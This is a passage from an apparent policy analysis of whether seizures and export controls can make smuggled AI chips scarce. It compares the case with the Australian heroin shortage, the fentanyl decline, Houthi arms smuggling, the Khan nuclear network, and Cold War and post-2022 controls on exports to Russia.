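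Degenhardt, Day and colleagues report in *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (2006) that opioid deaths among Australians aged 15 to 54 fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001 and stayed at about that level for the next three years. Regular users eventually found heroin again, but when Gilmour, Degenhardt and colleagues described the market in *Using intervention time series analyses* (2006), it still cost more and was weaker than in the 1990s. The Australian shortage therefore lasted years longer than the American methamphetamine shortage.

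Moore and Schnepel followed 6,886 people charged with opioid possession in New South Wales before the shortage, and compared them with other drug offenders. Cocaine offences in the opioid group more than doubled in the first year and then returned to normal. Methamphetamine offences rose 37 per cent in the first year and stayed high. Even so, the shortage saved the lives of about one in 48 of the opioid group over eight years.

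If deaths are a fair measure of heroin use, users cut back by only about 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. RAND's simulation of cocaine smuggling assumed a cut of 2 per cent. So it took an enormous price rise to reduce heroin use substantially, and 18 months of slightly higher prices would have reduced it very little.

Researchers disagree about how unusual the shortage was. Dietze and Fitzgerald argued that Australia had a heroin glut in the late 1990s and that supply was returning to normal. In reply, Degenhardt and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that breaks many data series into a few underlying patterns. Across 17 indicators, the main pattern separated the months before January 2001 from those after it, while a much weaker one corresponded to the glut. Because the two patterns were uncorrelated, they concluded that the glut and the shortage were independent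 events. That does not follow, because the method always produces uncorrelated patterns. But nobody in the dispute denied that supply had dropped suddenly, which is what matters for judging enforcement.

It is less clear whether the police caused the drop. The Australian Federal Police had doubled its funding and its presence in Asia between 1997 and 2000. The amount of heroin it seized each year rose from an average of 127 kilograms to 524, while the number of seizures nearly halved, so officers were catching much larger loads. In October 2000 an operation in Fiji seized 357 kilograms and shut down a front company. Police sources believed that two groups had been bringing in most of Australia's heroin in shipping containers, and that both then abandoned the Australian market.

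The police had an obvious interest in this explanation, and the groups may have had other reasons to leave. Profit margins were low, and less heroin was coming out of South-East Asia. But reduced production alone does not explain why the shortage reached Australia at least a year before other countries supplied from the same region reported one. Degenhardt and colleagues concluded that enforcement was probably one of several causes. Much later, Moore and Schnepel still could not say how much of the shortage enforcement explained.

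The seized heroin itself can account for only a small part of the price rise. Seizures in 2000 equalled about 30 per cent of annual consumption, compared with 10 per cent in earlier studies that found little effect on prices. At the higher rate, smugglers have to ship 1.3 kilograms instead of 1.1 for every kilogram that customers use, which raises the cost of each delivered kilogram by 18 per cent. Smugglers would also want more money for the risk, but hardly enough to multiply the street price by five. The departure of the large importers is a much better explanation.

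Australia was a small, remote market, and traffickers who left could sell the same heroin elsewhere. The couriers and postal smugglers who replaced the container shippers moved smaller amounts less efficiently, which may be why supply never fully recovered.

### Fentanyl since 2023

In the United States, deaths from synthetic opioids, chiefly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) suggests that deaths fell because of a major disruption to the trade, which Chinese government actions may have caused. Chinese companies supply many of the chemicals that Mexican traffickers use to make fentanyl.

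The DEA found that fentanyl became less pure through 2024. Its 2025 threat assessment also cited signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to get key ingredients because some Chinese suppliers had grown wary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. Drug users also noticed a change. Vangelov and Reuter, in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, searched a Reddit forum about fentanyl for the word "drought". It appeared in one thread in 760 between January 2020 and June 2023, and in one in 28 over the next 16 months.

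Deaths fell in Canada too, which makes a purely American explanation less likely. Reuter also argued that weaker demand would have pushed prices down, and they had not fallen. EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, reported that he did not think the overdose antidote naloxone could explain the drop in deaths either.

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity does not prove lower supply, since dealers may be selling just as many pills with less fentanyl in each. But dealers would also dilute pills if they were short of fentanyl, and a buyer who pays the same for a weaker pill is paying more per unit of fentanyl. Filter's other objection, that Reddit users do not represent fentanyl users in general, is stronger, though the purity figures do not depend on Reddit users.

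*Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) finds that death rates in 45 states had peaked before the middle of 2023, so a shock that began then can't have started most of the declines. It could still have sped them up, and the sharpest slowdown in every region did come in 2024. A Cato Institute commentary also accepts a temporary shock as one possible cause, but gives more weight to safer drug use and wider access to naloxone.

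Researchers who agree that the fentanyl supply fell disagree about where in the supply chain the disruption began. Austin, Timbs and Potter (2026), in *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain*, compared shipping records, fentanyl seizures and overdose deaths, and attribute much of the decline to operations against Mexican cartels' production and smuggling. If they are right, the fentanyl shortage is better evidence for attacking trafficking networks than for controlling ingredients. Their account explains the fall in Canadian deaths less well, unless the same cartels supplied much of Canada's fentanyl.

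In the western United States the shortage appears to be over. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) reports urine tests of people in treatment for drug use. In the West, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose to about 50 per cent above their starting level by the third quarter of 2026. Over the whole period, they fell by 38 per cent in the Northeast, 34 per cent in the Midwest and 65 per cent in the South. Western users had also moved from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. A lasting shortage of Chinese ingredients would not easily explain a rebound confined to one region.

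A supply shock probably contributed to the fall in deaths, but the evidence that China caused the shock is weaker. China's earlier ban on fentanyl production had disappointing results because, as Dasgupta notes, it created an opening for producers in Mexico.

### Inputs and routes

Jonathan Caulkins told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026), a Washington think tank, that seizing a big drug shipment does not hurt traffickers much because "they can usually just replace it". The comparison of enforcement to a tax also depends on traffickers being able to replace what they lose.

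The price of smuggled chips can rise far above the cost of smuggling them when smugglers cannot replace the chips they lose. Suppose chip suppliers turn away half of the smugglers' orders. Half as many consignments then reach the buyers, who bid up the price until demand falls by half. Policing a route can't easily cause this kind of shortage, because smugglers can switch to another route.

Inputs can also be easier to police than traffickers' boats, because a company that buys 191 tonnes of ephedrine leaves invoices. When Correctional News described The Oregonian's investigation, the DEA was spending $20 million a year tracking ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, a small sum even compared with the $55 million BIS spends on enforcing export controls.

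But an input is worth controlling only if buyers have no good substitute for it. In later work with Weinberg, Dobkin and Nicosia found that when American states restricted sales of cold medicine, the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by 36 per cent. They saw no change in consumption, which suggests that users were getting methamphetamine made elsewhere. The famous shortages are also unrepresentative. Moore and Schnepel point out that most supply shocks are too small and brief for researchers to measure their effects, so the average crackdown achieves much less than the one in 1995 did.

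### Which conditions hold for AI chips

Interdiction is in one respect more promising for AI chips than for any of these drugs, because Nvidia and TSMC are the only source of an H200. Traffickers could replace Czech ephedrine with Canadian pseudoephedrine, but a smuggler refused by every supplier of Nvidia chips cannot buy an H200 anywhere else.

However, the chipmakers are not diverting the chips. The DEA could close companies that depended on sales to traffickers, but the US government wants Nvidia to keep selling to lawful customers worldwide, so it has to find the customers who resell to China. If a few large cloud companies divert most of the chips, removing them could cause a severe shortage, as the departure of two importers may have done in Australia. Hundreds of small resellers would be much harder to remove. Heroin traffickers who left Australia could sell in other countries, but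 an operation built to supply China has no comparable market elsewhere, so its owners have more reason to try again.

Substitutes also weaken interdiction. Chinese companies can use domestic chips, buy weaker Nvidia chips under licence when sales are allowed, or rent computing power abroad. None of these is as good as owning the best hardware, but each reduces what a company loses when a smuggler fails to deliver. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close off the last option, much as the DEA extended its rules from powder to tablets.

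A shortage is possible even though China refuses to help. Mexico had no chemical controls in 1995, but methamphetamine still became scarce because the United States and some of the countries producing the chemicals acted. Chip controls also begin at the source. But because Mexico had no controls, investigators could not identify the foreign suppliers of ephedrine found there, and American officials have the same difficulty with servers inside China. Tracking by the chip maker might partly make up for this.

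Chips also last for years, while drugs are used up and have to be replaced. If a company owned 30,000 smuggled chips and expected to add 10,000 a year, an 18-month halt in deliveries would leave it with 30,000 chips instead of 45,000. It could keep training models on them throughout. Its hardware would be older and its competitors further ahead, but it would not face the sudden loss that drug users faced in 1995. To hold back a company like this, a chip shortage would have to last for years, as Australia's heroin shortage did.

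## Weapons for Yemen and the Khan nuclear network

Methamphetamine and heroin became scarce after a few large suppliers dropped out. The trade in nuclear equipment similarly lost a large supplier after a cargo intercepted in October 2003 helped bring down the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Governments have made about 140 seizures of weapons and parts bound for the Houthis in Yemen, but the Houthis still build and fire missiles.

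The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement, took Yemen's capital in 2014 and control the country's north-west. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on them in 2015. Iran supplies them for political reasons and does not need to make a profit, so it can absorb losses that would ruin a smuggler. A typical naval seizure of small arms costs Iran about $1 million, according to *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a study by the US think tank The Century Foundation.

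### Seizures on the way to Yemen

The Century Foundation's database lists the known seizures between 2013 and 2025, about 11 a year. Since 2015, foreign navies have seized 40,000 to 50,000 rifles, rocket launchers and other weapons at sea, along with more than 2 million rounds of ammunition. Yemeni forces and customs officers made many of the other seizures. The examples below also draw on the Wilson Center's *Houthis*, a timeline of naval seizures; statements by CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East; and the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025).

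| Date | Seized by | Where | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | US and Yemeni navies | Dhow off Yemen | Rockets, anti-aircraft missiles, explosives |
| February 2023 | British navy, with US support | Vessel apparently coming from Iran | Anti-tank missiles, fins for ballistic missiles |
| January 2024 | US military | Off Somalia | Ballistic missile motors |
| June 2025 | Yemen's National Resistance Forces | Dhow from Djibouti | 750 tons of weapons and parts |
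| August 2025 | Yemeni security forces | Port of Aden | Drones, jet engines, control equipment |

The National Resistance Forces, a faction loyal to Yemen's government, announced in July 2025 that they had seized 750 tons of weapons from a dhow, a traditional cargo boat, on its way to a Houthi port. The cargo included at least six anti-ship cruise missiles, more than 50 of the seeker heads that guide missiles to their targets, and over 100 drone engines. Officials in the force said the crew had described twelve earlier trips in 18 months. If each trip carried as much, the patrols caught one load in 13, or about 8 per cent. This is only a rough guide to the interdiction rate, because the crew's account came through their captors and the earlier loads may have been smaller.

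Patrols have rarely caught the most important parts. The Century Foundation found that patrols had captured five ballistic missile motors in the whole war, all from the January 2024 shipment, and that the Houthis still depended on Iran for motors. Israel told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that the Houthis fired 101 ballistic missiles at it between September 2024 and early July 2025. The five motors seized in ten years of war would have powered about one in 20 of those missiles.

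### From dhows to containers

On Iran's main route, dhows transfer their cargo to smaller boats off the Yemeni coast, and trucks carry it inland. Another route runs through Djibouti and Somalia. Traders also send parts from China in ordinary shipping containers, and smaller items such as guidance systems come overland from the Emirates and Oman.

Traffic shifted between these routes as the war changed. Until about 2020, Saudi-led forces restricted the Houthi ports and held many of the inland roads. Suspicious transfers between ships at sea peaked during this period. The Houthis then reopened the roads by capturing territory, and Saudi Arabia eased the port restrictions after a truce in 2022. Transfers at sea fell because smugglers had easier ways in. The Century Foundation tracked activity at four smuggling sites and found that when one route closed, another became busier.

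The cargo changed too. Houthi workshops were visibly making weapons by 2018, and in 2024 and 2025 more than 80 per cent of seized items were parts, materials or machinery for making them. Smugglers can hide these among ordinary freight. In November 2024, Yemeni officers searched a container from China declared as school supplies for about 50 companies. Three undeclared cartons held ship-tracking receivers, radio spectrum analysers and voltage converters. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen believes that the owner delivered the cartons at the last minute to avoid further checks, knowing that the shipping office finished its paperwork two days before loading.

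Seizures at the government-controlled port of Aden rose in 2025 largely because more cargo was arriving there. Israeli air strikes had damaged the Houthi port of Hodeidah, and the United States had designated the Houthis a terrorist organisation, so shipping lines diverted to Aden, which handled 38 per cent more cargo in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. That July, customs officers opened two containers declared as building materials and found that they mostly held other goods, including carbon fibre for drone wings. The panel saw no attempt to conceal the goods, because the ship had originally been heading for Hodeidah.

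For a time, officers at al-Abr, a desert junction on the road from Oman, warned colleagues in neighbouring Marib about suspicious trucks, and the Marib forces made several major seizures of drone and missile parts. Between 2020 and 2022, the government and its Saudi-led allies replaced the experienced officers to ease a political dispute, and the forces at al-Abr and Marib stopped sharing intelligence. Soldiers then went unpaid for up to six months at a time and became easier to bribe.

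### Whether the attacks became fewer

Houthi attacks on ships declined, but politics explains the timing better than seizures do. The Century Foundation counts more than 115 attacks on shipping between October 2023 and October 2025. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen counts at least 25 attacks on merchant ships in the year to July 2025, but also says that only nine of the 25 were on merchant ships. On either figure, most of the attacks came before that year. The Houthis paused for a ceasefire in Gaza in January 2025 and resumed in March. They sank two cargo ships in early July, within weeks of losing the 750 tons, and announced an end to the campaign in November after another ceasefire.

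Some shorter pauses in 2024, lasting between a week and 11 days, may have had more to do with supply. The Century Foundation thinks the Houthis very likely ran out of weapons, though it accepts that other explanations are plausible. If seizures did contribute, they delayed the Houthis by at most 11 days each time.

The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen said the arms embargo is "totally ineffective" unless UN member states enforce it properly. The panel had no arms expert when it wrote this, but the number of missiles still being fired supports its judgement.

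The Houthis grew stronger in 2026. By September they had taken control of the Bab el-Mandeb Strait at the mouth of the Red Sea, according to *How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The smuggling continued. *Dramatic speedboat raid in Bab Al Mandeb strait halts weapons shipment* (Aldroubi, 2026) reported increasing attempts to bring in drone and missile parts, and *Houthis increase smuggling networks in African conflicts* (Shehadi, 2026) described growing Houthi activity in Sudan, Eritrea and Somalia. *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that investigators found seven parts for an advanced medium-range missile among shipments seized at Aden, and that the documents named a Chinese supplier.

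The UN panel's latest report explains that such parts are hard to stop because customs categories often do not separate goods by their technical features or possible military use, according to Khabar Agency's *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026), a Yemeni press account. Import figures can point to suspicious patterns but cannot prove who used the goods. In November 2026 the Security Council tried to cut off the supply of commercial parts and chemicals for Houthi weapons, according to Kossaify's *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile* (2026). The Council also asked for the panel to grow from four members to six, Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026) reports.

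### How Khan's network worked

The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan with designs for gas centrifuges and knowledge of the firms that made the parts. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope used in bombs. One centrifuge separates very little, so an enrichment plant connects thousands of them. Khan bought parts for Pakistan's own plant, then sold the technology to Iran from about 1987 and later to North Korea and Libya.

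Libya started buying in 1997 and later ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Khan provided the designs and expertise. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled orders, money and freight. A few European engineers, some of whom had known Khan for decades, arranged production in several countries. A Malaysian factory machined centrifuge parts, Turkish firms supplied electrical equipment and a South African workshop built the piping system. According to the Malaysian police, people at the factory believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Most of the people who made the equipment needed no nuclear knowledge, and only a handful understood how everything fitted together.

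### The BBC China

In late summer 2003, a consignment from the Malaysian factory left Dubai for Libya on the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship. American and British intelligence officers were tracking the shipment. At their governments' request, the owner diverted the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts in early October. They missed at least one more container, which reached Libya in March 2004. By then Libya had given up its programme, and it reported the delivery to inspectors.

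The officers knew about the cargo because they had spent years infiltrating the network. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in February 2004 that American and British spies had mapped its front companies, scientists, finances and factories. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supervised work at the Malaysian plant, later said he had passed information to the CIA.

Libya had wanted to escape sanctions for years and had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, so the seizure alone did not persuade it to disarm. But Libya could not easily explain the containers. It soon let American and British experts visit its weapons sites, and in December it publicly renounced nuclear weapons. It then handed over equipment, documents and details of its suppliers.

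This evidence made it much harder for Pakistan to protect Khan. He confessed on television in February 2004, received a pardon and spent five years under house arrest. Malaysia detained Tahir that May, and in September South African police found the piping system packed in 11 shipping containers. The network had lost its main source of expertise, its organiser and its secrecy at about the same time. Fear of prison can't explain the collapse, because many of the network's other members received light sentences or none.

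### Whether anyone replaced Khan

In *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, found no clear successor to Khan's network that offered the whole package of designs, parts and technical help. It warned that some of Khan's associates had escaped the law and might resume business. A successor could also have stayed hidden, as Khan's sales did for years.

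Individual suppliers were easier to replace. Iran and North Korea kept buying parts abroad through their own networks. They already had Khan's designs and could make centrifuges themselves. Iran had installed roughly 19,000 by 2013. The intelligence services broke up the network in time to stop Libya, but by then Iran had been a customer for 16 years.

### Replaceable and irreplaceable people

A member of a smuggling network is replaceable if the others can find someone with similar skills and contacts before deliveries suffer much. The dhow crews and truck drivers who supply the Houthis are replaceable, and so are many of the trading companies, since new ones can buy the same commercial parts. Khan was irreplaceable because very few people knew how to build an enrichment plant and were willing to sell that knowledge. His network also had replaceable members, including the factory whose staff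 thought they were working for the oil industry.

Stopping the BBC China mattered more than stopping a Houthi arms shipment because an enrichment plant is useless until nearly everything has arrived and works together, while the Houthis can fire a single missile without waiting for the rest of a shipment. The difference wasn't that a nuclear buyer needs only a few items, since Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges and the five containers held only part of the order.

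Intelligence also got closer to the organisers of Khan's network than to those arming the Houthis. Khan's pursuers had a source among the engineers and knew who organised the sales. The Century Foundation found that nobody had captured a senior Houthi, Iranian or Lebanese operative entering or leaving Yemen during the war. When naval patrols catch a crew, the Iranian and Houthi officials who plan the shipments can send another boat.

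Chip smuggling looks more like the supply of weapons to Yemen than like the Khan nuclear network. Chinese buyers want thousands of identical chips, chips from different brokers can work together, and brokers don't need to know how to make a chip. Seizing the order for 2,400 H100s that CNAS described would have stopped less than 1 per cent of the computing power in the smuggling allegations that Epoch AI had counted by the end of 2025.

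Chip smuggling only partly resembles arms smuggling to Yemen. Iran can keep sending weapons after a seizure, but losing a $120 million order could bankrupt a private chip smuggler. Chinese companies also can't copy the Houthis' switch from finished weapons to common parts, because nobody can assemble an H100 from components sold on the open market.

Some members of a chip-smuggling network may be hard enough to replace to be worth pursuing, such as a financier who can pay for thousands of servers in advance or an employee at a server maker who approves suspicious orders. Investigators would have to find these people before seizing the goods, which might mean letting some shipments through while they watched. The chips in those shipments would keep working for years. Khan's pursuers accepted a similar tradeoff when they watched his network instead of closing it at once.

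Exposure would also put less pressure on chip buyers than it put on Libya, whose government wanted better relations with the West and had to explain what was in the containers. A Chinese data centre that buys smuggled chips breaks no Chinese law and can look for another broker. Anyone replacing Khan would have needed rare expertise and years of contacts with nuclear suppliers, while a capable electronics trader could probably take over a chip broker's business within months.

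## Computers for the Soviet Union and microchips for Russia

Western governments have tried twice to keep computing hardware from Moscow, first during the Cold War and again since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. This hardware resembles AI chips more than drugs or missiles do, because civilian companies make it, most of its customers are lawful, and a trader needs only a plausible company to order it. Trade records also cover Russia's imports since 2022 far better than any records cover cocaine, so economists can estimate the controls' effects on quantity and price separately.

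### CoCom and the Soviet shopping list

In 1949 the United States and its allies began to control exports of militarily useful commercial goods to the Soviet bloc. They worked through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, an informal body of NATO allies and Japan. Each country issued its own licences. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* notes that the United States tended to set far tighter limits than its allies, which gave more weight to trade.

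The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), based on intelligence about Soviet methods, describes two programmes for getting around the controls. One collected documents and single samples for weapons designers to study, and the other bought equipment in larger numbers for factories. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western machinery for making microelectronics.

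In the early 1980s Soviet designers submitted over 3,500 requests a year for specific Western items, and the collectors met about a third of them. The Pentagon took this as a sign that export controls, counter-intelligence and company security were having some effect. But the unmet requests stayed on the list, and if collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would meet 70 per cent within three years. This assumes that the remaining items were no harder to get, which probably overstates the collectors' success. Still, it suggests that the controls delayed many acquisitions without preventing them. Of the items that Soviet officials judged most significant, about 76 per cent had probably been under some form of Western government control.

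One sample could be enough for the Soviet Union to copy a technology. Soviet engineers copied an American machine for testing memory chips, which saved them several hundred man-years of work. They also made a version of Intel's 8080A processor and kept part of its model number to avoid confusion. The Pentagon expected copying to become much harder as chips grew more complex, and for AI chips it has. A company that took apart an H100 would still need a factory as advanced as TSMC's to make another.

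### The VAX computers

The best-known interception of the period involved VAX computers, which the Digital Equipment Corporation of Massachusetts made for civilian and military customers. On 9 November 1983, West German customs officers in Hamburg detained computer equipment on its way to the Soviet Union. *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983) thanked the West German finance minister for the detention on behalf of the US Treasury. Later that month, Swedish police and customs officers were watching four more crates in the port of Helsingborg. According to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983), Digital had apparently delivered the cargo to South Africa, so its records would have shown an ordinary export to a country outside the Soviet bloc.

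Other VAX machines had already disappeared. The West German businessman Richard Müller had supplied the Soviet Union with electronics for more than a decade when he was put on a government list of forbidden customers in 1981. Time magazine reported that he still bought two new VAX computers between 1981 and 1983 from Digital's own West German subsidiary, through a firm he controlled. He had to do little more than use a different company name to evade the list.

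The trade continued after the Hamburg seizure. In December 1988 US Customs announced the arrest of a man in Miami who had allegedly tried to ship a $1.1 million VAX 8800 to Bulgaria. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the investigation covered six American cities and eight foreign countries.

### Operation Exodus

US Customs led Operation Exodus, a 1980s campaign against illegal exports of defence technology. Time's *Taking the low road to China* describes one sting in New Jersey, in which twenty agents arrested five people who thought they had just completed a $1.25 million deal to send military equipment to China.

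Cargo searches could go badly wrong. At Dulles airport outside Washington, Customs officers took three crates off a Soviet airliner, and Moscow accused the United States of banditry. Time's *Halting strategic exports* reports that the crates held ordinary navigation equipment, radiation meters and spare parts for a fertiliser factory, none of which was under embargo. The Coast Guard had the same difficulty when it searched for drugs.

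Morehead, in *Export Controls*, argued that American attempts to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc routinely failed. Some of the trouble was bureaucratic. In 1983 a Senate subcommittee considered giving the head of Customs the authority to enforce export law and wider powers of search and seizure, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Export Administration Act of 1983*. Ten years later the Commerce Department and Customs still shared the job and cooperated poorly. Congress's auditors, in GAO's *Export Controls*, called this perhaps the most serious obstacle to effective enforcement. They also found that arrests, indictments and convictions had fallen in 1992. But the fall is weak evidence of how much smuggling was going on, because both agencies had cut their agents by then, partly because controls on the former Soviet bloc had eased.

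Nobody knew what share of illegal shipments the officers stopped. The National Academy of Sciences' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) found that reliable figures on the controls' effectiveness were very difficult to obtain.

The panel was more confident about the cost to the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, it estimated that the controls had cost American companies $9.3 billion in sales in 1985 and the economy 188,000 jobs, without significantly improving national security. The panel still considered export controls necessary, but it wanted the United States to align its rules with its allies' and end the Pentagon's effective veto over sales. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the study and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over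 US limits on high-tech exports*.

Supporters of the controls cited a larger number. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* quotes a Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. But that figure measures the damage from technology that got through. To justify $9.3 billion in lost sales, the Pentagon would have had to estimate how much greater the damage would have been without the controls.

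### How much still reaches Russia

After the 2022 invasion, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several other governments banned a wide range of exports to Russia. They also agreed on a list of 50 types of goods that Russian weapons makers need most, from integrated circuits to bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks these goods by adding up what other countries report selling to Russia, because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures.

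*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods fell to well under half their pre-invasion level within months. Direct sales from the countries imposing the controls almost stopped. Imports from China began to recover by late 2022, and China now supplies about three-quarters of the total, up from between 25 and 30 per cent before the war. But the total has never returned to its old level, even though Russia's arms factories need more of these goods than before.

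The true fall may be smaller. The Emirates publish no product-level trade figures, although about 5 per cent of Russia's battlefield goods came from there in 2023. Other governments have a reason to hide sales that might anger Washington. Risinger and colleagues compared the published totals with records of individual shipments and found signs that China and Hong Kong in particular were underreporting.

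Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Trade Sanctions* by using Russian customs records of individual shipments up to the end of 2023. The sanctioning governments banned different products at different times, so they could compare shipments of the same product from a country that had banned it and from one that had not, before and after the invasion. This separates the effect of a ban from a general surge in demand for, say, electronics.

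Egorov and colleagues found that imports covered by a ban fell by 62 per cent. The abstract of their December 2025 version gives 55 per cent, though its summary still has the older number. Imports of banned products from ten countries friendly to Russia, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, rose by 150 per cent. Nearly all of the increase was in goods made elsewhere, mostly in the countries that had imposed the bans. Total imports of the banned products from all sources were still 27 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

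The loss hurt Russian industry. Revenue at companies that had imported the banned goods before the war fell by about 14 per cent relative to similar companies, and by about 20 per cent at science and technology companies. Companies with military contracts suffered about as much as the others.

The controls look much less effective for the goods that matter most in weapons. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of components that Ukrainian intelligence had identified as critical to Russian weapons, and the value of these imports may even have risen. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), written for the French economics institute CEPII, compared import volumes in 2021 and 2023. Extra supplies from non-sanctioning countries had fully replaced what Russia lost for 73 per cent of strategic product types, compared with 37 per cent of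 all sanctioned products.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the fall of more than half that the KSE Institute found, since Emlinger and Lefebvre took their strategic products from the same list. The difference is partly due to method. Emlinger and Lefebvre counted types of product, so a minor type of bearing counts as much as all of Russia's imported processors. The KSE Institute added up dollars, so a few expensive categories can pull the total down. Underreporting by China and Hong Kong probably widens the gap. Most likely, Russia lost a substantial part of its ordinary industrial supplies but put enough effort and money into parts for weapons to keep getting most of them.

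### New routes and new companies

Smugglers and traders switched countries much as cocaine traffickers had switched routes. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russian imports of sanctioned products from Turkey more than tripled between 2021 and 2023, while those from Armenia grew elevenfold from a small base. Simola (2023), in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, found that sales of some products from Central Asia and the Caucasus grew sharply, though these regions still supplied only a moderate share of Russia's imports.

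Before the war, Russia bought integrated circuits mainly through the Netherlands. Hong Kong then became the largest source, and Risinger and colleagues think some of what it sells is marked-up Western hardware. But its monthly sales hardly match what Dutch suppliers alone used to provide. Malaysia had a shorter boom in mechanical and optical parts. Its exports to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025.

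Blacklisting an exporter does not prevent its owner from opening another company, as Müller showed in the early 1980s. Most trade statistics record countries and products, not companies, so they cannot be used to measure how quickly a new firm replaces a blacklisted one. Egorov and colleagues provide the nearest measure, having tracked imports month by month after each new ban. Imports of the banned product from friendly countries had risen noticeably by about the fourth month. In that time a trader had to find a supplier, set up payment and move the goods, so replacing a front company on an established route presumably takes less time.

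### Pressure on banks

A trader can replace a lost company more easily than create a new bank. In December 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that allowed the United States to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. These sanctions, which penalize firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned buyer, threaten a bank's access to the dollar, which is usually worth far more to it than its Russian business.

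India is the clearest example of the effect. In 2023 its monthly sales to Russia of electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods were between $1 million and $10 million. They climbed to $69 million in June 2024. In July a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to the association of Indian banks with a barely disguised threat. Sales still reached $137 million in August, but fell to $7 million in September.

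Risinger and colleagues mainly credit the American threat, but also mention Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade. The timing fits reasonably well if the August deliveries were already under way when the letter arrived. Similar warnings changed behaviour in Central Asia. Chinese banks seem to have become more cautious too: a source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that China sometimes stops payments.

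The 95 per cent fall in one month is a far larger effect than any seizure has had on this trade. But the threat closed only one route, and Russia could look for the same goods elsewhere. If the threat had made battlefield goods much scarcer overall, the prices Russia paid should have jumped. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a later edition of the KSE Institute's study, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found no immediate rise in the premium on Chinese goods after the December 2023 order.

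Payments for AI chips may be similarly vulnerable. A front company that orders servers worth $120 million needs a bank to receive the buyer's money, and that bank may value its access to dollars more than this customer. But the bank would first have to recognise that the payment was for smuggled chips. Indian banks could see that the money came from Russia, whereas a payment from China to an Asian electronics company is ordinary.

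### What Russia pays

*From Sanctions to Price Surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a study from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, examines whether the bans raised prices even for goods from countries that had not imposed them. It compares the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned products before and after the invasion, then looks more closely at exports from China and Turkey. The prices of controlled goods that China shipped to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar Chinese goods sold elsewhere rose by 9 per cent. Turkish exporters charged Russian buyers 25 to 55 per cent more than other customers for sanctioned goods, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026).

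Trade totals in dollars can make export controls look less effective than they are. Russia spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13 per cent fewer of them, so the price of each roughly doubled.

Other estimates of the price effect range from nothing to a fourfold increase:

| Study | Goods | Extra price | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Battlefield goods from China, 2025 | About 300% | What China's other customers pay |
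| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Battlefield goods from all countries, most of the war | Under 50% | World prices |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic goods | 122% | The same goods before the war, allowing for price changes elsewhere |
| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned goods, to the end of 2023 | No relative rise | Unsanctioned goods, by weight |

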